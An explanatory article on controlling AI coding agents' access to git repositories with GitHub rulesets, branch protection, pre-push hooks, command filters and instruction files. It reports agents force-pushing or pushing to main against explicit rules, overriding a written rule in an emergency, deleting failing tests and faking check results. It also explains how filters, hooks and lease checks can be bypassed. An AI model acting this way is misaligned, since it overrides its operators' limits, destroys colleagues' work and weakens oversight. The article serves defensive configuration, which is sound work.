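# Branch protection, required review and restricted push rights for AI coding agents

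## How code reaches the main branch, and how a coding agent can damage it

Branch protection, required review and restricted push rights are settings on the server that hosts a software project's code. They control which accounts may change which parts of the project, and what has to happen before a change goes in. Software teams have long used them to keep one person's mistake out of the finished product. The same settings now apply to coding agents, which are AI systems that edit code and run commands, including the commands that send changes to the server, with little or no step-by-step direction. A pull request is a proposal to merge a change into a project's code, and *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites GitHub's own count of more than 17 million pull requests from agents in June 2026.

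GitHub is a service that hosts projects kept in git, the most popular program for recording the successive versions of a project.

### From an edit to a live website

Suppose an online shop charges too much for shipping, and the fix is a one-line change. The shop's code is in a repository, which holds the project's files and every recorded version of them. The shared copy is on GitHub's server. A developer, or an agent on the developer's computer, first makes a clone, which is a private copy to work in. A clone normally contains the whole history, as GitHub's *About Git* explains, so every up-to-date clone is also a backup.

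Editing the line changes only the clone. To record the edit, the developer makes a commit, a snapshot of the project with a short message attached. Git links each commit to the one before it and labels it with a hash, a string of characters computed from its contents. A branch is a named line of commits. One branch, usually called `main`, holds the version that the team treats as official. By custom, the developer commits the repair to a new branch, called something like `fix-shipping-fee`, and then pushes that branch. Pushing it sends the new commits to the server and leaves `main` unchanged.

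Then the developer opens a pull request, which asks the team to merge the new branch's commits into `main`. GitHub displays the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, and colleagues comment on it, ask for changes or approve it. According to Treude and Baltes, a pull request does five jobs at once. It groups changes for testing and merging, gives reviewers a place to inspect them, keeps the reasons for them, records who proposed and approved them, and lets outsiders contribute without write access.

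Continuous integration is the practice of automatically building and testing every change as it arrives, alongside human review. On GitHub it runs as workflows, which are automated jobs that start on events such as a push. One of the shop's workflows might compute the shipping fee for a few sample baskets and fail if any fee is wrong. Some workflows also publish packages or update servers, so they hold secrets, meaning passwords and keys to other systems.

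Once the repair has an approval and passing tests, somebody presses the merge button and it goes onto `main`. The repository's settings determine whether either is required before merging. According to GitHub, "some repositories" require an approving review. Engineers call the conditions for entering a branch its merge gate, and a repository can easily have none.

The last step is deployment, which makes the new version available to customers. On many hosting services, a merge triggers deployment automatically. Vercel, which hosts websites, creates a production deployment whenever a new commit reaches the production branch, which is `main` by default. Netlify does the same.

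Most of this path is only a convention. Unless the owner has configured the server to reject direct pushes, anyone with write access can commit the repair on `main` in their clone and run `git push`, skipping the separate branch, the pull request and the review. The tests may still run, but only after the code has reached the shared `main` branch, and the deployment goes ahead.

### What the server can tell about who acted

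A program that pushes code has to prove which account it is acting for by presenting a key or a token. A token is a long string that stands in for a password, belongs to an account and often carries limits on what it may do. An agent on a developer's laptop usually uses the developer's own credentials, which are already set up there. A developer who described one such arrangement on the engineering blog Karakun (2026) summed up the result as "so the server sees me".

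GitHub's detailed records identify the credential used for a change, but not who was using it. The activity view lists direct pushes, merges, force pushes and branch deletions, each with the authenticated user, according to GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository*. For large customers, the audit log can also include a hash of the token, the type of authentication and the token's permissions, according to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*. GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) announced token and key details for git activity as a public beta. An investigator can therefore trace everything one token did, but if a person and an agent share the token, those fields don't show which of them acted.

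GitHub's own agent, Copilot, is an exception. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, Copilot's audit log entries include an `actor_is_agent` field, always set to true, and the name of the person who started the work. Enterprise owners can view the last 180 days of these entries. But when another company's agent pushes with a developer's token, the log records the push as the developer's.

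Permissions also don't distinguish the agent from the developer. A server rule applies to an account, so the agent may do anything to `main` that the developer's account may do.

### What can go wrong, and what git can bring back

A vague request can be enough to make an agent do harm, even with no attacker and no bad intent. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 routine operations tasks, including deleting stale branches, resetting a branch and reverting a bad commit. They varied only the wording of each task's instruction, with confirmation prompts switched off. Depending on the agent and model, between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted hit a wrong target or went further than the task required. When the agent acted, 67.9% of runs were safe if the instruction named its target exactly, but only 8.6% were safe if it used the vaguest reference,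 such as "the old one". Agents acted almost as often when the wording placed the task on a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it did not (65.5%).

Those percentages are not accident rates, because the benchmark used deliberately vague instructions, simulated the heavier systems and tested models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, well below the current best. The models' tendency to pick a plausible target and go ahead probably carries over to real use.

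**A bad commit pushed straight to `main`** is the mildest case within git itself, because the previous snapshot is still in the history and `git revert` adds a new commit that undoes the bad one. Reverting does not change the copies colleagues have already downloaded, or a server that is already running the bad version. It also leaves the bad commit in the history. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* demonstrates the problem with an oversized file. Even if the next commit deletes the file, every future clone still downloads it, and removing it from the history means rewriting every commit from the one that added it onward. A password that an agent commits by mistake stays readable in the same way, so the sensible remedy is to replace the password.

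**A force push can discard other people's commits.** An ordinary push can only add commits to a branch. Git rejects it if the server's branch has commits that the pusher's copy lacks, as adamj.eu's *Git* (2023) shows. A force push turns off that check and replaces the server's history of the branch with the pusher's, so the branch loses any commits a colleague added in the meantime. The official Git manual warns of this.

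Agents often have to force-push after rebasing, a common way of tidying a branch. Rebasing rewrites the branch's commits on top of newer ones, so the server rejects an ordinary push if it already has the old commits. *Cursor agent force-pushed despite explicit "ask for permission" rules*, a January 2026 report by xinbenlv, describes an agent in the code editor Cursor that force-pushed after a rebase, although the workspace rules required it to ask before any git operation. It used a milder form, `--force-with-lease`, which fails if the server's branch is no longer where the pusher's clone last recorded it. The user reported no loss.

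People can usually recover from a force push if they notice it soon, because the discarded commits still exist for a while without a branch name leading to them. *git push --force and how to deal with it* (Novikov and Turner, 2017) describes two ways to restore them. A colleague who pulled recently can push the good version again. Otherwise, someone can look up the hash of the last good commit and create a new branch from it on GitHub's website, because GitHub does not remove orphaned commits at once. The activity view can list a repository's force pushes, which helps in finding that hash. Git also keeps a reflog, a record of which commits a clone has been on, but according to the guide *git reflog*, it exists only on that machine and is never sent to the server. Delay is risky because git's routine clean-up eventually deletes commits that nothing leads to, by default once they are a few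 months old.

Overwritten branch history is a problem that predates coding agents. In 2024 someone opened an issue titled *main branch history overwritten* on a public GitHub project because a run of merged pull requests had vanished from `main`. The reply was that force pushing was now limited. A less reliable report, 孫昊's *Concurrent autoiter sessions force-pushed each other*, describes one agent session wiping out another's four files and half an hour of work on the same branch. The post blames two ordinary pushes that crossed, but git would have rejected the second one, so some command must have forced it. The agent that had written the lost files still had their contents in its conversation and wrote them out again.

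If an agent commits the deletion of hundreds of files, a git revert restores them. If the agent deletes a branch, GitHub can restore the branch from its pull request, and someone's clone may still contain the commits. Git can't restore files that were never committed, because it has no copy of them. A deployment can also start before the files are restored. When an agent emptied two main branches in August 2026, the Karakun author recovered every file, but a production deployment had already started.

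A deletion can also come back after someone repairs it. In timetobuildbob's *When an Agent Deletes Itself*, a person moved the branch back to its last good state, but the agent's next session pushed the bad state again. This happens because the agent's clone still has the bad commit on top of the good one, so its push only adds a commit, and git accepts it without a force push. Repairing the branch with a revert avoids this, because the agent's clone is then behind the server and an ordinary push from it fails.

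**A change can be merged through a pull request that no second person reviewed.** Treude and Baltes cite figures from Faros AI, which sells analytics about developers' work. Faros compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, across 22,000 developers, and found that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review when AI use was highest. The figure comes from pull-request records, which don't show whether a developer examined the change in a conversation with the agent, so the true rise may be smaller.

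Git can revert such a merge as easily as any other commit, but somebody has to notice the fault first, and a subtly wrong shipping fee is harder to notice than an emptied branch. By the time anyone finds it, other changes may depend on the code, and removing it would then take separate work.

**An unreviewed push can set off a workflow or deployment.** Git's history helps least here because the harm happens outside the repository. A push to the production branch can replace the live site within minutes. Vercel and Netlify let the owner roll back to an earlier version, which restores the site's code but doesn't refund customers who paid the wrong fee, unsend an email or bring back deleted database records. Ji and colleagues recount a 2026 incident at PocketOS, whose software car-rental businesses used. An agent with a task in the test environment reportedly deleted the production database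 and its volume-level backups. As far as their account goes, no push was involved, but a workflow with the right secrets could do the same, and the deleted data wouldn't be in any commit.

Keeping the agent off `main` does not fully close this route, because Vercel also builds a preview from a push to any other branch, and workflows can start on those pushes too. Whether a workflow starts depends partly on the agent's token. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* explains that, to prevent endless loops, most actions with the built-in token that GitHub gives a running workflow do not start further workflows. Actions with a personal access token can start them, so an agent that uses a developer's personal token can set off the same automation as the developer.

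### What the repository owner has to decide

An owner who lets an agent push at all has to settle several things, and leaving the defaults in place settles them too.

- **What enforces a rule.** A rule can be a sentence in the agent's instructions, a script on the developer's machine that blocks certain commands, or a setting on the server. The Cursor user had only the sentence.
- **Whose account the agent uses.** With the developer's account, the agent inherits every right the developer has and its pushes go on record under the developer's name. A separate account takes some setting up, but the server can then treat the two differently.
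- **Where the agent may push.** The answer could be every branch, every branch except `main`, or only branches reserved for agents. The narrower the area, the fewer colleagues' commits a force push can discard.
- **What may run before a person has looked.** Tests on a harmless copy are one thing. A workflow that holds the keys to the production database is another, and the same push can start both.
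- **Whose approval counts.** The developer who asked the agent for the change may be the only person who has read it, or may not have read it either. The owner has to say whether that person's approval is enough, whether a colleague must look, and whether a second AI system can stand in for one.

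## Setting the rules on the main branch

GitHub can refuse a push or a merge only if somebody has written rules for the branch, which is then called a protected branch. An agent that can run git can usually also run GitHub's command-line tool, so it can merge pull requests as well as open them. 德田 (2026), in *GitHubのルールセットで「意図しないマージ」を防ぐ*, recommends setting the limits on GitHub because a team can tell its agents not to merge but has no guarantee that they will comply.

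Repository owners can write the rules as a branch protection rule, which GitHub now calls classic, or as a ruleset. A ruleset is the newer option, a named list of rules that applies to every branch whose name matches a pattern. GitHub is focusing its development work on rulesets, and in August 2026 it added a button that converts a classic rule into a ruleset, according to GitHub's *Automatically migrate branch protection rules to repository rulesets* (2026). Large projects are switching too, including the Gutenberg editor, whose repository moved to rulesets in July, according to WordPress's *Transitioning To Rulesets In The Gutenberg Repository* (2026).

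Both kinds work on any public repository. On a private repository, they require a paid plan, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*.

### What each rule refuses

The first rule to switch on requires a pull request, so the server rejects a `git push` that would put new commits straight onto `main`. Karakun reports that the agent in its incident used ordinary direct pushes, which deleted 151 files from one main branch and 723 from the other. This rule would have blocked those pushes if it had applied to the developer's account.

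On its own, the pull request rule in a ruleset requires a pull request but no approval, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. An agent can therefore open a pull request and merge it a few seconds later.

The owner can set a number of required approvals, and the server refuses the merge until that many reviewers with write access have approved. The author of a pull request can't approve it. The owner can also have GitHub cancel existing approvals when the diff changes, or require someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest version. Without either option, an agent can add code that nobody has read to its branch after approval, and the old approval still counts. GitHub considers cancelling approvals the safer choice for owners who worry about this.

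Someone can still merge an approved pull request on their own machine and push the result. With either option on, the server accepts that push only if its contents exactly match the merge GitHub would have made.

A required check is an automated test that the owner picks by name, such as the online shop's shipping-fee test. The server blocks a merge while the check is failing or missing, and it also blocks direct pushes of untested commits. By default, the branch being merged must also contain the latest commits from `main`, which catches two changes that pass separately but break each other.

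Checks have some weak spots that matter more with agents around:

- GitHub accepts "skipped" and "neutral" results as well as successful ones.
- Any account or app with write access can set the result of any check, so an agent could report a pass for a test that never ran. The owner can prevent this by choosing the one app whose results count.
- Two jobs with the same name can produce ambiguous results, so GitHub tells owners to keep job names unique.
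- An agent can change the test itself. 德田 describes agents deleting tests that fail as an ordinary occurrence, and only a reviewer who reads the diff will notice.

A related rule, new in September 2026, blocks a merge until GitHub has scanned the head commit for passwords and keys and someone has resolved every alert about them, according to GitHub's *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026). This keeps exposed passwords and keys out of `main`, but the agent has already pushed them to the server on another branch, so the team should still replace them.

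The rule against force pushes is on by default in both systems. The server refuses any push that would replace the history of `main`, even with `--force-with-lease`, so colleagues' commits stay on the branch. Moving `main` back to an earlier commit also takes a force push, so a team without a bypass right has to repair damage by reverting the bad commit, which is safer.

The rule against deletion is also on by default. If someone asks an agent to clear out stale branches and it tries to delete `main` by mistake, the server rejects the deletion.

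The last main rule limits who may push. In classic protection, the owner lists people, teams or apps, and the server refuses pushes from everyone else except administrators. Only repositories that belong to an organisation have this setting. Merging a pull request counts as pushing. *Why Dependabot auto-merge fails on protected branches (and how to fix it)* (Claerhout, 2026) describes a workflow that could approve routine updates but not merge them, because the identity it ran under wasn't on the list. The restriction is useful to an owner who wants a person to press the merge button, because without it any account with write access, including the agent's, can merge a pull request that has its approvals and has passed its checks.

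In a ruleset, the "restrict updates" rule blocks pushes from everyone without a bypass right. A bypass right covers the whole ruleset, so an owner who wants people with that right to follow the other rules has to put "restrict updates" in a separate ruleset.

Both systems have more specialised rules, such as requiring signed commits, a successful trial deployment or a merge queue. Private repositories on GitHub's Team plan can also have push rulesets, which block a push to any branch if it changes certain paths or adds files over a size limit.

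### Patterns, layers and new rulesets

Both systems can select branches by pattern, but a pattern can easily miss some. An asterisk does not match a slash (GitHub, *Creating rulesets for a repository*), so `release/*` covers `release/2` but not `release/2/hotfix`, while `release/**/*` covers both. The rules should target every branch that triggers a deployment. Bashi AI, a London fintech startup, applied its rules to `production` as well as `main` because a push to `production` went live automatically (Manji, 2026, *Who Approved This?*).

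If several rulesets match a branch, all of them apply, and where they conflict the strictest version applies. In an example from GitHub's *About rulesets*, a ruleset requires three approvals and signed commits, while a classic rule on the same branch requires two approvals and a linear history. The branch then requires three approvals, signed commits and a linear history. An owner can therefore add a ruleset without weakening existing protections. Only one classic rule applies to a branch, however, and GitHub acknowledges that it can be hard to know which.

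| | Classic rule | Ruleset |
|---|---|---|
| Several matching rules | Only one applies | All apply, in their strictest version |
| Administrators | Exempt unless the owner changes a setting | Bound unless they are on the bypass list |
| Limit on who may push | A list of people, teams and apps | "Restrict updates", plus a bypass list |
| Suspending the rules | Edit or delete the rule | Set the status to "disabled" |
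| Release tags | Not covered | Covered by a separate tag ruleset |

Anyone who can read a repository can also read its active rulesets, so a developer can check what applies without asking an administrator.

A new ruleset is "disabled" by default, so an owner who fills in the rules but overlooks the status menu has protected nothing. Kaschimer (2026), in *GitHub Branch Protection Rules vs. Rulesets*, advises running a new ruleset for a week or two in "evaluate" mode, which logs what it would have blocked. Some owners won't find that mode. GitHub's general list of statuses has only "active" and "disabled", and its instructions mention "evaluate" only for rules about commit messages and similar details. An owner can instead leave the classic rule in place until the ruleset is shown to work, which is safe because GitHub enforces both.

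### Accounts that the rules do not bind

Administrators are exempt from classic branch protection rules by default. Even if a rule requires a pull request, two approvals and a passing test, an administrator can push directly to `main` unless "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" is turned on. Kaschimer points out that in small and medium teams the administrator is usually also a developer. An agent that uses that developer's login has the same exemption.

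Applying the approval rule to administrators made a large difference at Bashi AI, which had three engineers and many agent sessions, most of them using the technical lead's administrator account. Until late September 2026, administrators could merge without the required approval, and most merges went in without it. The team then extended the rule to administrators, but for a few more days it still switched enforcement off for individual merges. Manji found that from 3 October all 263 merges into `main` apart from those of a dependency bot had a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's. An agent had submitted some of those approvals through the lead's account, so although the rule held, a person may not have read every change.

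Only accounts on a ruleset's bypass list are exempt from its rules. The list can include roles, teams and apps. In May 2026, GitHub also allowed individual users, partly to support service accounts (GitHub, 2026). Each entry has one of three levels of bypass.

With "always allow", the account can push directly, and GitHub doesn't ask for confirmation first. In *Ask Before Bypassing Rule Violations*, a thread on GitHub's discussion forum, a user with this right describes pushing to the main branch and seeing a message, once the change was already in, that the push had bypassed the rules. A developer might notice the message and feel alarmed, but an agent in the middle of a long task may carry on.

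With "for pull requests only", the account has to open a pull request instead of pushing directly, but it can merge that pull request without the required approvals or checks. The third bypass type, "exempt", skips the rules with no prompt and no prominent trace in the logs. According to GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025), it is meant for trusted, high-volume automation, and it also reproduces the list of who may push from classic branch protection. A coding agent may be high-volume automation, but if an owner exempts it, the rules no longer block it and no prompt warns that it is bypassing them.

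Sometimes an agent needs to be on the bypass list because it cannot comply with a rule. When GitHub let owners add its Copilot cloud agent to the list in November 2025, the agent could not sign commits, so a rule requiring signatures disabled it altogether, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025). The safe way to make such an exception is to move that rule into a separate ruleset and add the agent to that ruleset's bypass list only, because the bypass also exempts the agent from any other rules in the same ruleset, such as required approvals.

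Another common gap comes from treating rules on merging and rules on who may push as the same. In classic protection, different permissions lift them, and GitHub lists "Push commits to protected branches" and "Bypass branch protections" separately for custom roles. Someone with the push permission can push without being on the list of who may push, but GitHub warns that the other rules can still reject the push. In tests by the security company SpecterOps, applying branch protection to administrators enforced the rules on merging but not the limit on who may push.

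Restricting who may push to `main` does not stop an administrator's agent, because administrators can always push past that list. The server refuses the agent's push if the owner also requires an approved pull request and ends the administrators' exemption. An owner should check both settings, and who has permission to push past the list or merge without approvals. The "write" role has neither permission, "maintain" has only the first, and only "admin" has both, according to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*.

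Branch rules can't reliably restrict an account that can edit them. Administrators can edit them, and so can anyone with a custom role that includes "Edit repository rules", a permission that GitHub (2023) separated from the admin role. An agent should have neither the admin role nor this permission.

### A two-person repository with one agent

Suppose that two developers, Ines and Tom, run the online shop. Their organisation pays for GitHub's Team plan, and the repository is private. Ines is an administrator and Tom has the write role. The agent has an account of its own, also with the write role. Ines creates one ruleset:

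- **Status:** active.
- **Target:** the default branch, `main`.
- **Bypass list:** empty.
- **Pull request:** required, with one approval, which GitHub cancels if the diff changes.
- **Check:** the shipping-fee test, with results accepted only from the app that runs it.
- **Force pushes and deletion:** both blocked, as they are by default.
- **Restrict updates:** off, because with an empty bypass list nobody could update `main`.

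The table shows how these settings handle four events, and then what happens if Ines adds herself to the bypass list and lets the agent use her login.

| Event | Empty bypass list | Ines on the list, "always allow" | Ines on the list, "for pull requests only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct push to `main` | Refused | Accepted, with a message afterwards | Refused |
| Force push to `main` | Refused | Accepted | Refused |
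| Merge without review | Refused | Possible | Possible |
| Deletion of `main` | Refused | The rule no longer prevents it | Refused |

If the bypass list is empty, the rules apply equally to the agent, Tom and Ines, even though Ines is an administrator. A refused direct push loses no work, because the commits are still in the agent's clone, and the agent can push them to a new branch and open a pull request. Deletion has a second safeguard, since GitHub won't delete the default branch until somebody makes another branch the default. The block on force pushes also stops anyone without a bypass right from changing the default.

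An empty bypass list can delay work in a team this small. If Tom is on holiday, Ines can still approve the agent's pull requests, because the agent's account opened them, though whether the person who asked for a change should be its only reviewer is a separate question. Her own pull requests have no other person to approve them. The agent's account could do it, since the write role is enough, but an owner may not want that approval to count. So Ines's work waits, and she will be tempted to add herself to the bypass list. If she does, "for pull requests only" is the better choice, and the agent must never use her login.

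These settings also don't protect the other branches. The agent can still force-push over Tom's unfinished work or delete his branch, and its pushes there can still start workflows.

### The same settings in GitLab

GitLab calls pull requests merge requests and protects the default branch from the start. GitLab's *Protected branches* explains that the owner can require merge requests by setting "Allowed to push and merge" to "No one" and choosing who may merge under "Allowed to merge". Force pushes are blocked unless the owner allows them. Nobody can delete a protected branch with a git command, but people with the Maintainer or Owner role can delete it through the website or the API, and by default they can also remove the protection. Unlike in GitHub's rulesets, when several rules match a branch, the most permissive one applies, except for approval by code owners, according to GitLab's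 *Protection rules and permissions*. For example, if the rule for `main` lets no one push but a rule for `m*` lets developers push, developers can push to `main`.

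## Choosing what enforces a rule: the server, a local hook or a written instruction

If an agent pushes with its developer's credentials, a server rule that stops the agent stops the developer too. A developer who likes to put small changes straight onto `main` may therefore prefer to restrain the agent on their own machine. The rule "do not push to `main`" can go in any of four places:

- **The server**, where branch protection or a ruleset refuses the push when it arrives.
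- **A pre-push hook**, a script on the developer's machine that git runs just before it pushes. If the script fails, git cancels the push.
- **A command filter**, the part of the agent's own software that checks each command before the machine runs it.
- **An instruction file**, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, whose text the agent's software passes to the model.

The accident described on the Karakun developer blog on 28 August 2026 is a good test of all four, because the first harmful pushes came from inside a script.

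### How a unit test led to two empty main branches

The developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for routine maintenance, and asked it for a script to tidy a build configuration file. The script had a bug that made it write an invalid file. The agent also wrote a unit test, which is supposed to check one piece of a program in isolation. But the test imported the script, and importing the script ran all of it. Running the test therefore cloned two real repositories, wrote the broken file into each, committed it and pushed it to both main branches.

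When a build failed, the agent noticed and tried to undo the commits with `git revert`. This is normally the safe way to undo commits, but the agent was working in shallow clones, which contained only the latest commit. Git works out what a commit changed by comparing it with the previous one. Without a previous commit, git treated the latest one as having created every file in the repository, so reverting it meant deleting every file.

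The agent had used an option that prepares a revert without committing it, which allows time to check the result, but it committed and pushed without checking. A short summary of the prepared changes would have shown 151 deletions in one repository and 723 in the other. Git reported no error because every command worked as designed.

The agent switched to full clones and restored both branches before telling the developer. It had not checked what else its pushes had triggered, and one of the deletion commits had started a production deployment on Vercel. The build failed, so Vercel kept serving the previous version of the site. If the empty repository had built successfully, it could have replaced the live site. The developer credits luck for avoiding this.

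The developer had left both branches unprotected on purpose, accepting the risk of an occasional bad push in return for convenience. Both belonged to personal projects that nobody else pushed to.

Karakun argues that requiring the agent to open a pull request would have prevented both the broken file and the deletions. This is plausible, since no such rule was in force, but only if the rule also applied to administrators, because the owner of a personal repository is an administrator.

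The post also says that even automatic merging would have been safe, because neither change would have passed the tests. I am less sure that this is true of the deletions.

If the tests run as GitHub workflows, a commit that deletes every file also deletes the workflow files, so the tests would probably not run at all, instead of failing. A test that doesn't run blocks a merge only if the owner has made it a required check.

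Two weeks later, in another repository, the agent amended a commit that was already on the server and pushed it with `--force-with-lease`. Git rejected the push because the clone's information about the branch was out of date. The agent immediately repeated the push with plain `--force`, without fetching the branch to see what had changed, and the push succeeded. Nothing was lost, because the push replaced only the agent's own earlier commit.

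### What each safeguard can check

**The server** receives the new commits, the branch name and an account's credentials, so its rules apply regardless of which program or machine sent the push. According to Git's manual, even a forced push does not make a server accept what its owner has configured it to deny. However, an agent using the developer's account shares that account's bypass rights.

A pre-push hook can distinguish an agent's push from the developer's even when they share an account. Karakun's hook does this by checking environment variables, which are named values that a program inherits from the program that started it. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each set their own variables in every command they run. The hook refuses a push when these variables are present, including when the agent starts a script that runs git. When the developer pushes from an ordinary terminal, the variables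 are absent and the hook does nothing.

However, the hook protects only one machine, and possibly only some of the clones on it. By default, git looks for hooks inside each clone, and cloning a repository does not copy them. The script in the accident made fresh clones, so a hook installed only in existing clones would not have run. Git's documentation describes a setting that changes the hooks folder, which a developer can use to apply one folder to every repository on the machine.

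Some pushes never trigger the hook. A tool may push through a software library instead of the git command, and a merge through GitHub's website or command-line tool happens on the server. An agent can also deliberately switch the hook off or approve its own push.

**A command filter** checks only the text of the command the agent enters. Suppose a filter forbids commands that begin with `git push`. It refuses `git push origin main` but allows `python test_cleanup.py`, which doesn't mention git. Python then runs the test, which imports a script that starts git, and the filter doesn't check that later command. A guide from the University of Vermont describes the same division in Claude Code, which enforces its permission rules inside its own process, while shell commands start further processes outside it.

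According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's filter splits up commands that are joined together or placed in a loop, and refuses the whole command if any part is forbidden. But it can miss a forbidden command written another way. For instance, a rule against `git push` no longer matches if there is an extra option between `git` and `push`. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary. Where a limit has to hold, it recommends a sandbox, which restricts a program's access to files and the network. A sandbox without network access would have stopped the script's push, but it would also have stopped the agent from pushing its legitimate branches.

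The developer in the accident was relying on a more flexible filter, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier model judges each action and gives most of the approvals that a person otherwise would. Anthropic introduced auto mode after recording internal incidents in which agents took too much initiative, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a server. Auto mode is now widely used because it is the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

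Under default rules reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, the classifier should block force pushes and direct pushes to the default branch. In the accident, the agent's `git push origin main` still went through. According to Karakun, this happened because each command looked ordinary by itself, and the danger lay in the repository's state and the resulting diff. A fixed rule is more predictable because Anthropic applies a user's "deny" and "ask" rules before the classifier.

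Filters in other products may be cruder. In the forum thread *Allow Git Writes without Approval is BAD*, Cursor staff acknowledged that users had to choose between read-only git and letting the agent run every git command without approval.

**An instruction file** affects what the agent tries to do but doesn't check the push. Anthropic describes `CLAUDE.md` as "context, not enforced configuration". Such a file can still cover things that are hard to check mechanically. In its file, Karakun tells the agent to account for every file in a commit, to stop when the server rejects a push, and to report damage before repairing it. The first instruction would have caught the deletions if the agent had followed it.

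| Where the rule is | What it checks | Push entered by the agent | Push from inside a script | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Account, branch and commits | Refused, unless the account has a bypass right | Refused, unless the account has a bypass right | Every machine |
| Pre-push hook | Branch, commits and environment variables | Refused | Refused if the script uses the git command | Clones or machines with the hook installed |
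| Command filter | Text of the command | Refused if the text matches | Missed | Sessions of the agent software that has the filter |
| Instruction file | Nothing | Depends on the agent | Depends on the agent | Agents that load the file |

### Trials of the written rule and the hook

After the accident, the Karakun author tested the instruction file and the hook on throwaway repositories. The agent pushed a routine change straight to `main` when it had no git rules, but created a branch when a rule required changes to go through a pull request.

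In the next scenario, production was down, a bad commit on `main` had broken the build, and the team was waiting. In 2 of 7 runs, the agent pushed its fix directly to `main` despite the written rule. Both pushes were correct reverts that the agent had verified. That makes the result more troubling for anyone who relies on a written rule, because the agent understood the task but treated the emergency as a reason for an exception.

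With the hook installed, `main` stayed untouched in six more runs of the same emergency. Each time the agent pushed its fix to another branch and waited for approval.

The hook has an override that lets the developer approve a single push, and nothing technical prevents an agent from using it. In 12 more runs of the emergency, the agent never used the override, and `main` was untouched. In one variant, nobody mentioned the override. In another, the instruction file reserved it for the developer. The last variant added a message saying that the developer was on a flight, gave the agent full authority and did not want it to wait.

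The samples are very small. Two failures in seven runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 71% for the true failure rate. If the true rate were two in seven and the hook had no effect, six runs in a row would still be clean about 13% of the time. The runs also tested only one scenario, and the person who designed the hook carried them out.

The evidence that the hook refuses the pushes it is meant to refuse is better, because the author also wrote 22 checks that make real pushes against test repositories. The 12 runs tested whether an agent leaves alone a safeguard that it could switch off, but they are weak evidence that it does. An agent that used the override in 20% of runs would still have about a 7% chance of not using it in any of the 12.

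In January 2026, xinbenlv reported that a Cursor agent had force-pushed although its rules required it to ask first. The agent's command also skipped local hooks, so a pre-push hook would not have stopped the push. The report does not mention any hook in that repository, so the agent may not have bypassed one.

The Karakun author also replayed the task behind the original mistake five times with no rules. Every time, the agent wrote a script that was safe to import and checked its output before committing. The author then deleted two instructions about those errors. Five runs can't show that the mistake is gone, but keeping every such instruction makes the file longer. The model has to read the whole file in each session, and Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) warns that a long file weakens adherence to the instructions that matter.

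### Written rules that agents did not follow

Anthropic's advice is consistent with the emergency trials. Anthropic calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for preventing something that must never happen. Claude usually follows instructions, but it can fail to under pressure, in a long session or ambiguous situation, or when someone has planted hostile text in a file it reads.

Cursor users have reported several failures of this kind when there was no emergency. In *Curser ignored a rule*, Ellie had a rule against committing or pushing without permission, but the agent wrote a plan that included a commit and a push, then carried it out. Cursor's staff replied that models sometimes give less weight to constraints, especially prohibitions, and that this is more likely when a plan contains the forbidden step. They recommended a command filter, which was available with Ellie's subscription.

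An agent can also mistake an ordinary remark for permission. In *Committing and pushing when asked not to*, DaveAWRE reports telling an agent "Do it and let me review", after which the agent committed the work and pushed it to the branch of an open pull request. Staff suggested a rule that the agent should push only when explicitly told to, but DaveAWRE already had one.

Agents also sometimes fail to do what a written rule requires. In *Cannot instruct agent to auto-commit*, a user's agent would not commit its work automatically, despite a rule telling it to. Staff said inconsistent adherence to rules was a known issue, particularly with git. They suggested stating the exact commands and keeping conversations short, which may help, but whether the agent commits still depends on the model.

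None of these threads gives a failure rate, since people seldom post when an agent does as it was told.

### Force pushes and the lease check

Some agents have force-pushed when no rule prohibited it. In August 2025, zeroasterisk reported a case to the developers of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, in *should always require user confirmation before git push --force*. After the user pointed out a bug in a change the agent had already committed and pushed, the agent fixed it, folded the fix into the existing commit and force-pushed `main` without asking. The user reported no lost work, but the force-push could have removed a colleague's commit if one had arrived between the two pushes.

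*Cursor deleted my project all scripts without any alert* is a more alarming report but harder to rely on, because it is unclear which step did the damage. A user asked the agent to push a project to GitHub. When an ordinary push failed, the agent force-pushed to `main`, and the user could no longer see any files there. The user then used Cursor's own revert feature and lost local files as well.

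In the Gemini CLI, Karakun and xinbenlv cases, the agent had rewritten commits that were already on the server, so a force push was the obvious next step. Two of these agents first chose `--force-with-lease`, which is safer than plain `--force` but can still discard a colleague's work.

The reason is that the lease relies on the clone's own note of where the server's branch was last. Suppose Tom and an agent are both working on the shop's `fix-shipping-fee` branch:

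1. The branch ends at commit B, both on the server and in the agent's clone. The clone's note also says B.
2. The agent amends B, which produces a different commit, D.
3. Tom adds commit C after B and pushes it to the server.
4. The agent's editor fetches in the background. This downloads C and changes the note to C, but the agent's branch still ends at D.
5. The agent pushes with `--force-with-lease`. The server's branch is at C and the note says C, so the check passes. D replaces C on the server, and Tom's commit is gone from the branch.

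Without the fetch in step 4, the note would still contain B and the push would fail. The fetch makes the check pass even though nobody has looked at Tom's work. Git's manual warns that a background fetch "trivially" defeats the protection. The Karakun author had thought the lease was the safe form, but in a test after a fetch, the push discarded two commits.

Adding `--force-if-includes` closes this gap. Git then also checks the clone's reflog to see whether the agent's branch has ever incorporated the latest commit it fetched, so fetching alone is no longer enough (adamj.eu). In the example, the branch has never contained C, so git refuses the push. The option has no effect without `--force-with-lease`, or if the command names the exact commit it expects on the server. Naming that commit is an alternative protection, because a fetch cannot change which commit the command expects.

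Even the stronger check only tests whether the branch ever contained the colleague's commit, C. If the agent pulled C and later moved its branch back to before C, the push can still go through.

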